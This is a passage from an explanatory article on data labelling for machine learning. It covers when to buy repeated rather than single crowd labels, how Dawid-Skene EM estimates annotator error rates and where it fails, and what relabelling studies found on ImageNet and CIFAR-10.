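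The researchers measured flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of items for which a classifier can reproduce every possible labelling. In their theoretical bounds on error, a higher VC dimension favoured having fewer items with more labels each. Their experiments with artificial data showed the same pattern. With a total of 500 labels and p = 0.75, logistic regression and support vector machines, which draw a simple boundary between categories, did best with one label per item. Decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers did better with repeated labels, and trees benefited more the deeper they were allowed to grow.

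Repeated labelling helped these classifiers most when workers were right about 65% to 75% of the time. Excellent workers don't need checking, and when workers are right 55% of the time, a majority vote of three is still right only 57% of the time.

A larger budget favoured single labels. With trees of limited depth, repeated labels did better until the budget reached about 60,000 labels at p = 0.75, but only until about 4,000 at p = 0.55. With enough items, even a fairly flexible classifier can learn the general pattern despite the errors. In the 2008 and 2010 simulations, repeats won with decision trees, which Lin and colleagues also found to benefit from repeats.

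Other researchers have improved learning from single labels by modelling the annotators. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) cites Khetan and Oh's 2016 result that, with such a model, single labels outperform repeated ones once annotation quality passes a threshold. It also lists *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2018) among methods that allow for unreliable annotators.

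### Keeping part of the budget for doubtful labels

Chen and colleagues compared ways to use 12,000 labels on four language tasks. They simulated buying one or more labels per item by drawing labels at random from existing datasets in which several people had labelled each item. They trained models ranging from a simple word-based network to DeBERTa-XLarge, a language model with 750 million parameters.

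Three plans each used 12,000 labels. The first gave one label to each of 12,000 items, and the second gave three labels to each of 4,000. The third gave one label to each of 10,000 items, trained a model on them, and used the remaining 2,000 labels to relabel the 1,000 items with the most doubtful labels twice each. The best way to find these items was to pick those with the largest training loss, meaning that the model gave the assigned label a low probability. The researchers measured the loss before the model had time to memorise the wrong labels.

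| Task | 12,000 items, one label | 4,000 items, three labels | 10,000 items, 1,000 of them relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Textual entailment | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

The scores are averages over the models. Labelling everything three times scored lowest on every task with every model. Targeted relabelling scored 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than single labels, but the standard deviation between training runs was about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering. With three runs per result, these gains are suggestive at best. On the first two tasks, an automatic method that learns which categories annotators confuse did about as well without relabelling.

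The choice of items to relabel had a clearer effect. When Chen and colleagues relabelled 1,000 random items, one model scored 55.8 on sentiment, compared with 57.4 after targeted relabelling and 57.2 without relabelling. On the sentiment task, about 57% of the labels that the large-loss method flagged were wrong according to the gold labels. Later researchers have used related methods to find wrong labels in finished datasets.

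Large neural networks are very flexible, so their success with single labels seems to contradict the results on flexibility. Pretraining probably explains some of this success, since a network already trained on the language can learn a task from the general pattern of the labels. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, trained networks from scratch to recognise handwritten digits, and found that three to five labels per image worked best when 20% of labels were wrong. At 60% the best number was 11, and at 80% it was 15. Their setup differed from buying labels from people because they had only 60,000 images and the simulation drew fresh labels every time the network returned to an image. Some runs used more than 60 million labels, or about a thousand per image, so the results mainly concern efficient training and are only weak evidence about how to spend a labelling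 budget.

*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) makes the strongest recent case for relabelling. Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which makes software for finding label errors. Their method scores labelled and unlabelled items on the same scale, so each round of labelling can mix repeats with new items. A labelled item's score estimates how likely its current label is to be correct. It is a weighted average of an estimate from the classifier, one from each annotator who labelled the item, and a fixed guess that treats all categories as equally likely. The fixed guess lowers the score of items with few labels. An unlabelled item's score uses only the classifier's confidence and the fixed guess. The items with the lowest scores get the next labels.

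Goh and Mueller trained a classifier to choose one of four directions for a robot from its sensor readings. It started with 500 labelled items and 1,500 unlabelled ones, and received 100 new labels per round from simulated annotators. At every noise level, allowing items to be relabelled gave accuracy equal to or better than labelling only new ones. Goh and Mueller conclude that relabelling appears vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong.

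They present this as contrary to the 2014 study, which lacked a good way to choose items for relabelling. But their classifier was a set of decision trees, which the 2014 study had already found to benefit from repeated labels. The version without repeats also chose new items by a different, older rule, so some of the difference may come from better choices of new items rather than from relabelling. The 20% figure comes from one small dataset with artificial errors, so it shouldn't serve as a general threshold.

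Lin, Mausam and Weld had by then proposed their own methods for choosing between relabelling an example and labelling a new one, in *Re-Active Learning* (2016). Methods that retrain the classifier after every label are too slow for large models. Chen and colleagues estimate that retraining after each of 12,000 labels would take more than 30 years if each training run took a day.

These studies disagree mostly because they differ in the classifier, the accuracy of the annotators and the price of an item. Single labels are a good default when items are cheap and the classifier is simple, pretrained or supplied with plenty of data. Uniform repeats make sense when items are expensive, or when a small budget of poor labels has to train a flexible classifier from scratch. In either case, a developer can usually do better by setting aside some money for doubtful labels than by relabelling everything.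 We can learn little about shared bias from these results, since most of the experiments used independent, artificial errors. Chen and colleagues used real labels, but some of their gold labels were themselves majority votes, so an error that most annotators made would count as correct.

### How many raters an evaluation needs

The choice between repeated labels and new examples also arises for test sets. Lin and colleagues assume that test labels must be highly accurate. Google researchers have since found that the best way to spend the budget depends on what the test measures. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations based on real ratings of subjective qualities such as toxicity and offensiveness. One dataset has 107,620 social media comments rated by 17,280 people, and another has 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety by 123 people.

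The simulations measured how reliably a significance test at the usual threshold detected a real difference between two models. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. When models were scored by how often they matched the majority opinion, extra items helped more than extra raters. Random errors in test labels only shrink the gap between two models, and more items can make the smaller gap detectable, although each model's absolute score would still be too low.

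Extra raters helped more when the test measured how well a model matched the whole range of opinion. Two comments can have the same majority label even though raters were nearly unanimous about one and almost evenly divided on the other. A single rating of each comment cannot show this difference, however many comments the test includes. Korn and Welty conclude that the customary one to five raters per item is often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if the balance between the number of comments and the number of raters per comment suits the chosen measure, but a poor balance could give unreliable results even with more ratings.

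The training simulations assumed that each item has one correct label, so they treated every disagreement as an error. Ipeirotis and colleagues set aside cases where that assumption fails, such as deciding whether a racy celebrity gossip site is for adults only or needs parental guidance. Extra votes on such a site would give a more precise estimate of how many people hold each view, but they would not converge on a correct answer.

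## Estimating each annotator's error rates without an answer key

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. Snow and colleagues weighted their workers by skill, but they needed gold labels to measure it. Dawid and Skene (1979) had already shown, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, how to estimate annotators' error rates from their labels alone.

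Their data came from five anaesthetists, who read forms describing the health of 45 patients and rated each patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic from 1 to 4. The anaesthetists worked independently, and the first rated every patient three times, some weeks apart, so each patient had seven ratings. All seven agreed for only 16 patients, and there were no correct answers to check the ratings against. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) reprints the ratings.

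### From votes to error rates and back

Dawid and Skene describe each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each correct category and a column for each answer the annotator could give. Each entry is the probability that the annotator gives that answer when the item belongs to that category, so an annotator who never makes mistakes has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else.

The matrix holds more information than a single accuracy figure. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) fitted the model to five dentists' readings of X-rays. Four were very accurate on healthy teeth but less so on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better at detecting decay than at recognising healthy teeth.

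If the correct categories were known, anyone could fill in the matrices by counting. If the matrices were known, anyone could work out the most probable category for each item. Dawid and Skene had neither, so their algorithm alternates between the two:

1. **Guess the labels.** Each item starts with its vote shares as probabilities. A patient with five 2s and two 3s starts with a 71% probability of category 2 and a 29% probability of category 3.
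2. **Estimate the errors.** For each annotator, count how often they gave each answer to items in each category. A patient with a 71% probability of category 2 counts as 0.71 of a patient there. The same counts show how common each category is.
3. **Recompute the labels.** For each item and category, multiply the category's frequency by the probability of every answer the annotators gave, taken from their matrices. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
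4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

In symbols, step 3 is

P(category k | labels) ∝ π_k × Π θ_j(k, annotator j's answer),

where π_k is the frequency of category k and θ_j is annotator j's matrix. The procedure is a case of expectation-maximisation, or EM, a general way to fit models that contain unobserved quantities. Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, documents the same two alternating steps in its software for combining workers' labels.

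The anaesthetists' ratings show the kind of error step 2 can detect. For 19 patients, most of the ratings were 2. Anaesthetist 2 rated twelve of these patients 2, six 3 and one 1. If the majority was right, this anaesthetist rates a category 2 patient one step too high about 32% of the time. Anaesthetist 5 did so for two of the 19. A 3 from anaesthetist 2 is therefore weaker evidence against category 2 than a 3 from anaesthetist 5.

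Step 3 can overrule a majority. Suppose that an annotator who is right 90% of the time says yes, two who are right 60% of the time say no, and yes and no are equally common as correct answers. The yes is nine times as likely when the correct answer is yes as when it is no (0.9 against 0.1). Each no is 1.5 times as likely when the correct answer is no as when it is yes (0.6 against 0.4). The odds that the correct answer is yes are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8.

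### Why agreement can reveal skill

Annotators' labels can show who is accurate even when nobody knows the answers, because two accurate annotators will often both give the right answer, while independent mistakes coincide only by chance.

With yes-or-no questions, the argument is short enough to write out. Suppose that annotators make independent mistakes and are equally accurate on both kinds of item. Annotators 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate, A₁₂, satisfies

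2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Three annotators give three equations of this kind for three unknown accuracies, and the solution for the first annotator is

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

If their accuracies are 90%, 60% and 60%, the first annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. The right-hand side is 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, which gives p₁ = 0.9.

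The square root could also be −0.8, in which case the first annotator is right 10% of the time and the others 40%. Those accuracies would produce the same agreement rates. To choose between the two solutions, a developer has to assume that annotators are usually right. Swartz and colleagues make a version of this assumption, which is that each anaesthetist is more likely to give the correct rating than any particular wrong one.

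Two annotators are not enough, because one agreement rate cannot determine two accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the algorithm to labels from only two language models. The researchers took their starting estimates from 400 items that people had labelled, which supplied some of the missing information.

### When the estimates go wrong

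Skill is hard to estimate from a few labels. If two annotators label the same 100 items, their measured agreement rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so chance can easily hide the difference between 52% and 58%. More categories make the problem worse because each annotator's confusion matrix has more free probabilities: 2 for yes-or-no questions, 12 for four categories and 90 for ten. The anaesthetists' 315 ratings were used to estimate 63 unknown quantities.

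Pullin and colleagues point out that with so little data, EM tends to produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Patient 3 received four ratings of 2 and three of 1, and Dawid and Skene's solution gave category 2 a probability of 1.00. Swartz and colleagues refitted the model six times with Bayesian methods, which combine the ratings with prior assumptions about the anaesthetists, and got probabilities between 0.43 and 0.89. Pullin and colleagues' default assumption works roughly like adding eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct, to each row of a matrix, so no estimate can reach zero. Their refit left some doubt about five patients and almost none about the other 40.

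The starting guess can also determine EM's answer, because EM improves its solution in steps and stops when no nearby solution is better, even if a better one exists elsewhere. For example, patient 36 received four ratings of 3 and three of 4. Dawid and Skene's solution put the patient in category 4 with a probability of 1.00, while all six of Swartz and colleagues' refits favoured category 3, with probabilities between 0.60 and 0.98.

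The algorithm can settle on either category 3 or category 4 for patient 36, because each assignment leads to estimated error rates that rule out the other. Anaesthetist 1 rated patient 36 once as a 4 and twice as a 3, and gave 4s to only one other patient, number 11. If the algorithm moves patient 36 into category 4, no patient left in category 3 has a 4 from anaesthetist 1. The estimated probability that anaesthetist 1 gives a 4 to a category 3 patient falls to zero, which rules out category 3 for patient 36. If the algorithm moves patient 36 into category 3 instead, patient 11 is the only one left in category 4, and anaesthetist 1 rated patient 11 as a 4 every time. The estimated probability that anaesthetist 1 gives a 3 to a category 4 patient is then zero, which rules out category 4 for patient 36.

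Copied answers do more damage, because the method treats agreement as evidence of skill. Suppose the third annotator in the earlier example copies the second. They now always agree, so the same formula gives both an accuracy of 100%, although they are right only 60% of the time. The annotator who is right 90% of the time gets an estimate of 58%. A majority vote would also follow the copied answers, but without treating them as certain to be right.

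A shared bias has a similar effect without any copying. Suppose that 1,000 photographs include 50 huskies in snow, which six of seven annotators call wolves. These six label everything else correctly, including many other huskies, and the seventh makes no mistakes. The algorithm will label the 50 huskies as wolves and estimate that the six annotators made no errors and the seventh made 50.

### Later versions of the model

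The original model assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for every item in a category. In 2009, Whitehill and colleagues published a model called GLAD that lets items differ in difficulty. It gives each annotator an ability, α, and each item an easiness, β, and sets the probability of a correct label to

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)).

A very hard item has a β near zero, so everyone's accuracy on it is close to 50%. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD as simpler, with fewer quantities to estimate, but unable to represent an annotator who misses one category more than another. GLAD also doesn't solve the husky problem. Since β cannot be negative, under GLAD an annotator with positive ability never has more than a 50% chance of mislabelling an item, however misleading the item is.

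Pullin and colleagues describe a 2018 version by Paun and colleagues that pulls each annotator's estimated error rates toward the group's, which helps when some people have labelled very little. In simulations and examples, this version generally predicted labels better than the original model.

Raykar and colleagues (2010) also trained the classifier at the same time. In step 3, they replaced the category's overall frequency with the classifier's prediction for the item, then retrained the classifier on the new label probabilities. An item that resembles many clear positives therefore needs fewer votes to be labelled positive.

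In *Iterative Learning for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) proved a bound on how many labels a related algorithm needs. They assumed yes-or-no questions, random assignment of items to workers, and workers who are equally accurate on every item. If each worker labels enough items, the number of labels needed per item grows as 1/q, where q is the average of (2p − 1)² across workers and p is a worker's probability of answering correctly. No method that assigns the items in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For a majority vote, the number grows as 1/q². If a fifth of the workers are always right and the rest guess, q is 0.2, so 1/q is 5 and 1/q² is 25.

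The same approach can be used for feedback on an AI system's actions. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) estimate how reliable each simulated trainer is while a system learns by trial and error, and give less weight to unreliable or hostile ones.

### What better labels do for the classifier

More accurate labels don't always train a much better classifier. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, measured both label accuracy and classifier performance in simulation. Statistical offices calculate inflation partly from shop receipts, and they first have to sort the product names into categories such as milk and bread. For each of six categories, Beskorovainyi generated 700 artificial names that belonged to the category and 950 lookalikes, such as coconut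 milk.

The study simulated twelve annotators. Five were right 85% to 97% of the time, five 58% to 72%, and two 35% to 50%. Three, five or seven of them voted on each item. Beskorovainyi then trained two classifiers on the combined labels and tested them against correct labels. One used short runs of letters within each name, and the other used whole words.

| Votes per item | Label accuracy, majority | Label accuracy, Dawid-Skene | Letter-based F1, majority | Letter-based F1, Dawid-Skene | Word-based F1, majority | Word-based F1, Dawid-Skene |
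|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2% | 88.2% | 0.956 | 0.973 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| 5 | 87.3% | 94.4% | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.956 | 0.964 |
| 7 | 91.0% | 97.0% | 0.979 | 0.992 | 0.958 | 0.965 |

The label accuracies come from a separate run of 1,500 items with the same mix of annotators. Dawid and Skene's method improved label accuracy by six to seven points, but raised the letter-based classifier's F1 by only 1.2 to 1.8 points. Training already averages out random errors, which left much less to gain from better labels. Even majority labels that were about 81% accurate produced an F1 of 0.956. The word-based classifier gained less than a point, and it reached only 0.966 with perfect labels, so label errors were not its main problem.

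Beskorovainyi also tested a simpler weighting rule that a working system uses on tens of millions of receipt lines a day. Every annotator starts with a weight of 1. The weight rises by 0.1 each time they agree with the weighted majority and falls by 0.1 each time they disagree, within limits of 0 and 2. With three votes per item, this rule did no better than an ordinary majority vote, but with seven it improved label accuracy by about two points.

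The additive rule does poorly because the weight of any annotator who agrees with the majority more than half the time eventually rises to the limit. The median final weight was 2.0 for both the accurate and the mediocre annotators. Snow and colleagues' log-odds weights would have given the accurate annotators much more influence. Running the additive rule over the data up to twenty times hardly changed its accuracy.

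In the working system, a trained classifier can also vote as an extra annotator. Beskorovainyi warns that it could then reinforce its own mistakes, and suggests limiting the weight of its votes and having only people label some items, but did not test either precaution.

The simulation suited Dawid and Skene's method in several ways. The annotators made independent errors, as the model assumes. Even with three votes per item, each annotator labelled about 330 of the 1,320 training names in a category, whereas many workers on real crowd platforms label only a few items. Two of the twelve annotators were no better than chance, and when Beskorovainyi replaced them with mediocre ones, the method's advantage in label accuracy fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. It rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed members of the category more often than they wrongly accepted lookalikes,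 because a confusion matrix, unlike a majority vote, can correct for that tendency.

### Tests with people and AI models

There is some evidence from real annotators that estimating each annotator's skill reduces the number of labels needed. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine et al., 2025) presents a method for medical screening, where cases arrive one at a time and nobody knows beforehand which experts are best. The method uses EM to estimate one accuracy per expert instead of a full confusion matrix, which would require many more labels.

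The method asks two experts about each case and calculates the probability that their combined answer is right. If that probability is below a chosen threshold, it asks another expert. If two experts agree on a yes-or-no question and are each right 90% of the time, the probability is almost 99%. If they agree but are each right only 70% of the time, it is about 84%, so a threshold of 95% would require a third opinion. Bary and colleagues tested this on one artificial dataset and two with answers from real people. The method needed up to 50% fewer expert opinions than a version that did not adapt to each case, with similar accuracy. They measured the accuracy of the labels but did not train a classifier on them.

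Researchers have started to use AI models as annotators, but they disagree about whether estimating each model's skill is worthwhile. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) compares ways to combine the answers of several language models on three datasets. Its new methods were more accurate than majority voting and Dawid and Skene's algorithm for every combination of models, although this result comes from the paper that proposed them. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) proposes a procedure for eleven models that uses a plain majority vote. It cites earlier studies in which voting did better than Dawid-Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators, because the more complex methods fitted noise.

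*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends Dawid-Skene or GLAD when kappa between models is below 0.4, or when one model seems to have a distinct bias. The second reason is better, because a confusion matrix can correct for a single model that scores everything too high. Low agreement may only mean that the items are ambiguous, and agreement close to chance contains little information about which model is more accurate. High agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. If the models learned from similar text and make the same mistakes, their labels will have the same effect as copied answers, and the algorithm will assign its highest probabilities to the errors they share.

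## Relabelling crowd-labelled photographs in ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Most of the evidence so far on when relabelling helps comes from simulated, independent errors. ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two public collections of photographs, provide evidence from errors people actually made. Several teams have relabelled ImageNet's test images. For CIFAR-10, researchers bought three new labels for each of 50,000 images whose correct labels they already knew, so they could measure how the errors affected a classifier.

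### How ImageNet got its labels

The standard version of ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, from snakes to desktop computers. Untrained workers cannot choose among that many, so ImageNet's creators searched the internet for photographs of one category at a time and asked workers whether that category was present in each. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes this as validating a proposed label instead of classifying the image.

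*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes the errors encouraged by asking workers only whether a photograph shows a given object. One photograph of a feather boa is labelled "quill", which is a plausible answer for a worker who sees no better one. Many photographs show several objects, and the label names the one used as the search term. A few pairs of categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are also indistinguishable.

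More votes on the same question would not remove these errors, because showing every voter the same suggestion biases them all towards accepting it.

### Finding wrong labels in test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for wrong labels in ten popular datasets. To avoid checking every item, they used a method called confident learning. A classifier estimates the probability of each category for items whose labels it has not trained on. The method uses these probabilities to estimate how often items of one category have the label of another, such as tigers labelled as cheetahs, and therefore how many labels are wrong. It then flags that many items, choosing those where the probability of the given label falls furthest below that of the most probable alternative.

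Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged image and chose the existing label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted an error unless at least three workers chose the existing label. In ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which most researchers use as a test set, the method flagged 5,440 images and the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the full set. Across the ten datasets, the error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of sketches.

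The ImageNet figure is low because the method missed many errors. When experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet images, they found errors in 16% of those the method had not flagged, which would put the total error rate near 20%. But in more than half of the errors in unflagged images, the original label was correct and the image contained a second object. Excluding these cases, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of the labels were wrong.

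Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers. But on the images whose labels the workers had corrected, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last place to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at learning the systematic errors in the labels. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if these errors made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

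The choice of images probably exaggerates this reversal. A ResNet-50 flagged the ImageNet errors and suggested the corrected labels, so the comparison favours networks that make similar predictions. ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

### The 2020 relabelling of ImageNet

Beyer and colleagues used six classifiers to suggest labels for each image and added the original label to the candidates. Where all the classifiers agreed with the original label, they kept it without review, which left 24,889 images to check. Five crowd workers then judged whether each candidate was present in the image. The workers saw up to eight candidates at once, so they could compare "quill" with "feather boa", for example.

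"Are we done with ImageNet?" used Dawid and Skene's method to combine the workers' answers. For animals, it counted the original label as a sixth worker's answer, because ImageNet's animal labels drew indirectly on expert websites. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The other 3,163 images ended up with no label and were discarded.

A prediction counts as correct if it matches any of an image's new labels. By this measure, the original labels are 90.0% accurate, and the two best individual classifiers are just over 90.5% accurate.

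Some of the gains in accuracy on the original labels came from learning patterns in how those labels were assigned. Photographs of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so several labels can be correct. A classifier that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the best classifiers matched it 71% of the time. They had probably learned cues to which search had produced the photograph, and these cues would be useless outside ImageNet.

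The new labels have a similar weakness, because classifiers trained on ImageNet suggested the candidate labels and determined which images needed no review. An error that all the classifiers had learned could therefore remain in the new labels.

### Human errors compared with random ones

Neural networks can tolerate a lot of random error in their training labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added random labels to a fixed set of correct ones. One of their tests used CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. With ten random labels for every correct one, only about 18% of the labels were right, but a network still reached 85% accuracy. The networks also tolerated errors that favoured particular wrong categories, as long as the correct category stayed the most common. In *Deep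 Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that with unlimited data and ten categories, some networks can tolerate evenly spread random errors in up to 90% of labels.

Buying bad labels would be worse than this experiment suggests, because the errors would replace correct labels instead of being added to them. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels does more harm than adding wrong ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each photograph appeared about eleven times, and on average its correct label was more common than any other. The errors could depend on a photograph's category but not on the individual photograph.

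In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied labelling errors made by real people. They paid Mechanical Turk workers three cents for every ten photographs and collected three labels for each CIFAR-10 training image, creating a dataset they called CIFAR-10N. They trained the same kind of network on several versions of the labels and tested it on correct ones. For comparison, they also trained it on labels with artificial errors, which confused the same categories at the same rates but fell on random photographs within each category.

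| Training labels | Labels wrong | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0% | 92.9% | – |
| Majority vote of three | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One label per image | 17–18% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

Combining three labels per photograph halved the errors but raised the classifier's accuracy by only about two percentage points. Human errors reduced accuracy far more than artificial ones at every level of error. A classifier trained on single human labels, about 18% of them wrong, was slightly worse than one trained on labels with 40% artificial errors.

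The human errors clustered on certain photographs. If every photograph had been equally hard, at least one of the three labels would have been wrong for about 44% of photographs, and the majority vote would have been wrong for at most 8.3%. The actual figures were 40.2% and 9.0%. Wei and colleagues also grouped the photographs in each category by appearance, and found that error patterns differed between groups by much more than chance would explain.

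Clustered errors do more damage than random ones, for the same reason as in Angluin and Laird's example of a rare sort of item. Suppose, for example, that a small group of trucks face the camera and workers label most of them as cars. The network then learns to classify such trucks as cars. If the same number of errors were spread randomly across all trucks, most labels in every group would still be correct. Wei and colleagues found that their network memorised wrong labels more readily when people had made the errors.

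The damage also depends on the training method. DivideMix first picks out the images whose labels seem reliable, then learns from the rest without relying on their labels. Trained on single human labels, it reached about 95.2% accuracy, compared with 95.4% on correct labels. A developer with CIFAR-10N would therefore have gained more from changing the training method than from buying two extra labels per image. DivideMix was less successful on a version with 100 categories, where 40% of the labels were wrong, reaching 71% compared with 77% on correct labels. On that dataset, human errors lowered the accuracy of ordinary training by only about one point more than artificial errors did.

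### Relabelling guided by a model

If errors cluster on certain images, relabelling everything equally is wasteful. Chen and colleagues used a trained model to pick out doubtful labels once. The same idea can also run as a loop:

1. **Train** a classifier on the current labels.
2. **Rank** the items by how improbable the classifier considers their current labels.
3. **Relabel** the items at the top of the list, using people.
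4. **Retrain** on the corrected labels, and repeat until the money runs out.

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, added a correction for ambiguous images, which use up many votes before a majority forms. For an image with one label, their score is

score = −log p(current label) − H,

where p is the classifier's probability and H is its entropy, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over several categories.

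Suppose that three images are labelled "dog" and the classifier considers only cats and dogs. It gives "dog" a probability of 5% for the first image, so the score is 3.00 − 0.20 = 2.80. For the second, the probability is 40%. The label may be wrong, but the image is ambiguous, and the score is 0.92 − 0.67 = 0.25. For the third, the probability is 95% and the score is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15. Annotators therefore start with the first image, which has the highest score, and relabel it until one answer has a majority.

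Bernhardt and colleagues tested this in simulation, on chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10 photographs that each had about 51 labels from real people. They drew each new label at random, in the proportions that people had given. To get 90% of the photograph labels right, the procedure needed 2.5 times fewer new labels than relabelling images at random, and three times fewer for the X-rays.

To measure how relabelling affects a classifier, they started with 5,000 photographs and made 30% of the labels wrong. A network trained on these labels was 64.1% accurate. After the procedure had relabelled about a third of the photographs, accuracy rose to 68.4%, or to 70.9% when a network pretrained on unlabelled images did the ranking. Fully correct labels gave 73.6%. Relabelling improved a pretrained classifier less, from 78.7% to 80.3%, because the errors had lowered its accuracy less.

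Label quality and classifier accuracy were again only loosely related. When the researchers instead ranked images with a standard rule for choosing the most informative training examples, they corrected fewer labels, but the classifier's accuracy was almost the same, at 68.3%.

Relabelling can also stop a developer from choosing the wrong classifier. In one test with 40% of the evaluation labels wrong, mostly on hard images, a classifier with a true accuracy of 69.9% scored 45.9%, while one with a true accuracy of 65.8% scored 46.5%. After relabelling 10% of the images, the better classifier led by 0.07 percentage points, too little to be reliable, and after relabelling 20%, it led by 0.6 points. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the evaluation labels to an acceptable standard before cleaning the training labels.

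The method's developers acknowledge that it can still miss consistent errors that the classifier has learned. The simulation also treated the majority opinion as the truth.

### Networks that correct their own labels

Paying people to relabel is the expensive step, so a developer might have the network do it instead. Köhler, Autenrieth and Beluch (2019), in *Uncertainty Based Detection and Relabeling of Noisy Image Labels*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomly wrong. In each round, they picked the 5,000 images with the most uncertain predictions from a group of networks, and replaced the labels with those predictions. They then repeated the experiment, giving the selected images their true labels instead.

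| Stage | Wrong labels, own predictions | Accuracy, own predictions | Wrong labels, true labels | Accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 77.3% |
| After two rounds | 28.0% | 77.5% | 21.6% | 81.2% |
| After four rounds | 21.5% | 76.7% | 7.4% | 84.7% |

Self-correction removed nearly half of the label errors but did not make the classifier more accurate, whereas true corrections raised accuracy by more than seven points. True corrections also led to higher accuracy when almost the same share of labels was wrong. Accuracy was 81.2% with 21.6% of labels wrong after true corrections, and 76.7% with 21.5% wrong after self-correction.

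Köhler and colleagues explain that the networks could fix only the labels of images they already classified correctly, so the corrections gave the networks no new information. The remaining errors were on harder images, whose correct labels would have helped most. Self-correction had turned random errors into clustered ones, similar to those in CIFAR-10N. The experiment was a small proof of concept with a simple network, but it shows why the share of wrong labels is a poor measure of whether relabelling has worked.

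Self-correction is more promising when the correcting model uses information that the labels do not contain. Beyer and colleagues used BiT-L, a strong classifier also trained on other data, to remove suspicious labels from ImageNet's training set. They split the set into ten parts and, for each part, trained BiT-L on the other nine, so that it could not memorise the labels it was checking. They dropped the roughly 10% of images whose labels differed from its predictions. Training a ResNet-50 on the remaining images instead of the full set raised its accuracy on the relabelled test images from 82.5% to 82.8%. With ten times as much training, which gives a network more time to memorise errors, the gain was larger, from 81.6% to 83.3%.

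### When annotators can see a label

The results of relabelling by people depend partly on what the annotators see. In *The Re-Label Method For Data-Centric Machine Learning* (Guo, 2023), annotators see both the old label and the model's prediction. In a text classification task, the model's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 93.8% over two rounds. Guo did not include a group of annotators who saw neither label, so we can't tell whether such a group would have done better or worse.

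An annotator who is unsure may accept the suggested label, an effect known as anchoring. If several annotators see the same suggestion, a majority may accept it without checking it. Anchoring is especially dangerous when the suggestion comes from the model under test. Guo proposes using the same loop on evaluation labels, where every wrong suggestion an annotator accepted would raise the model's score.

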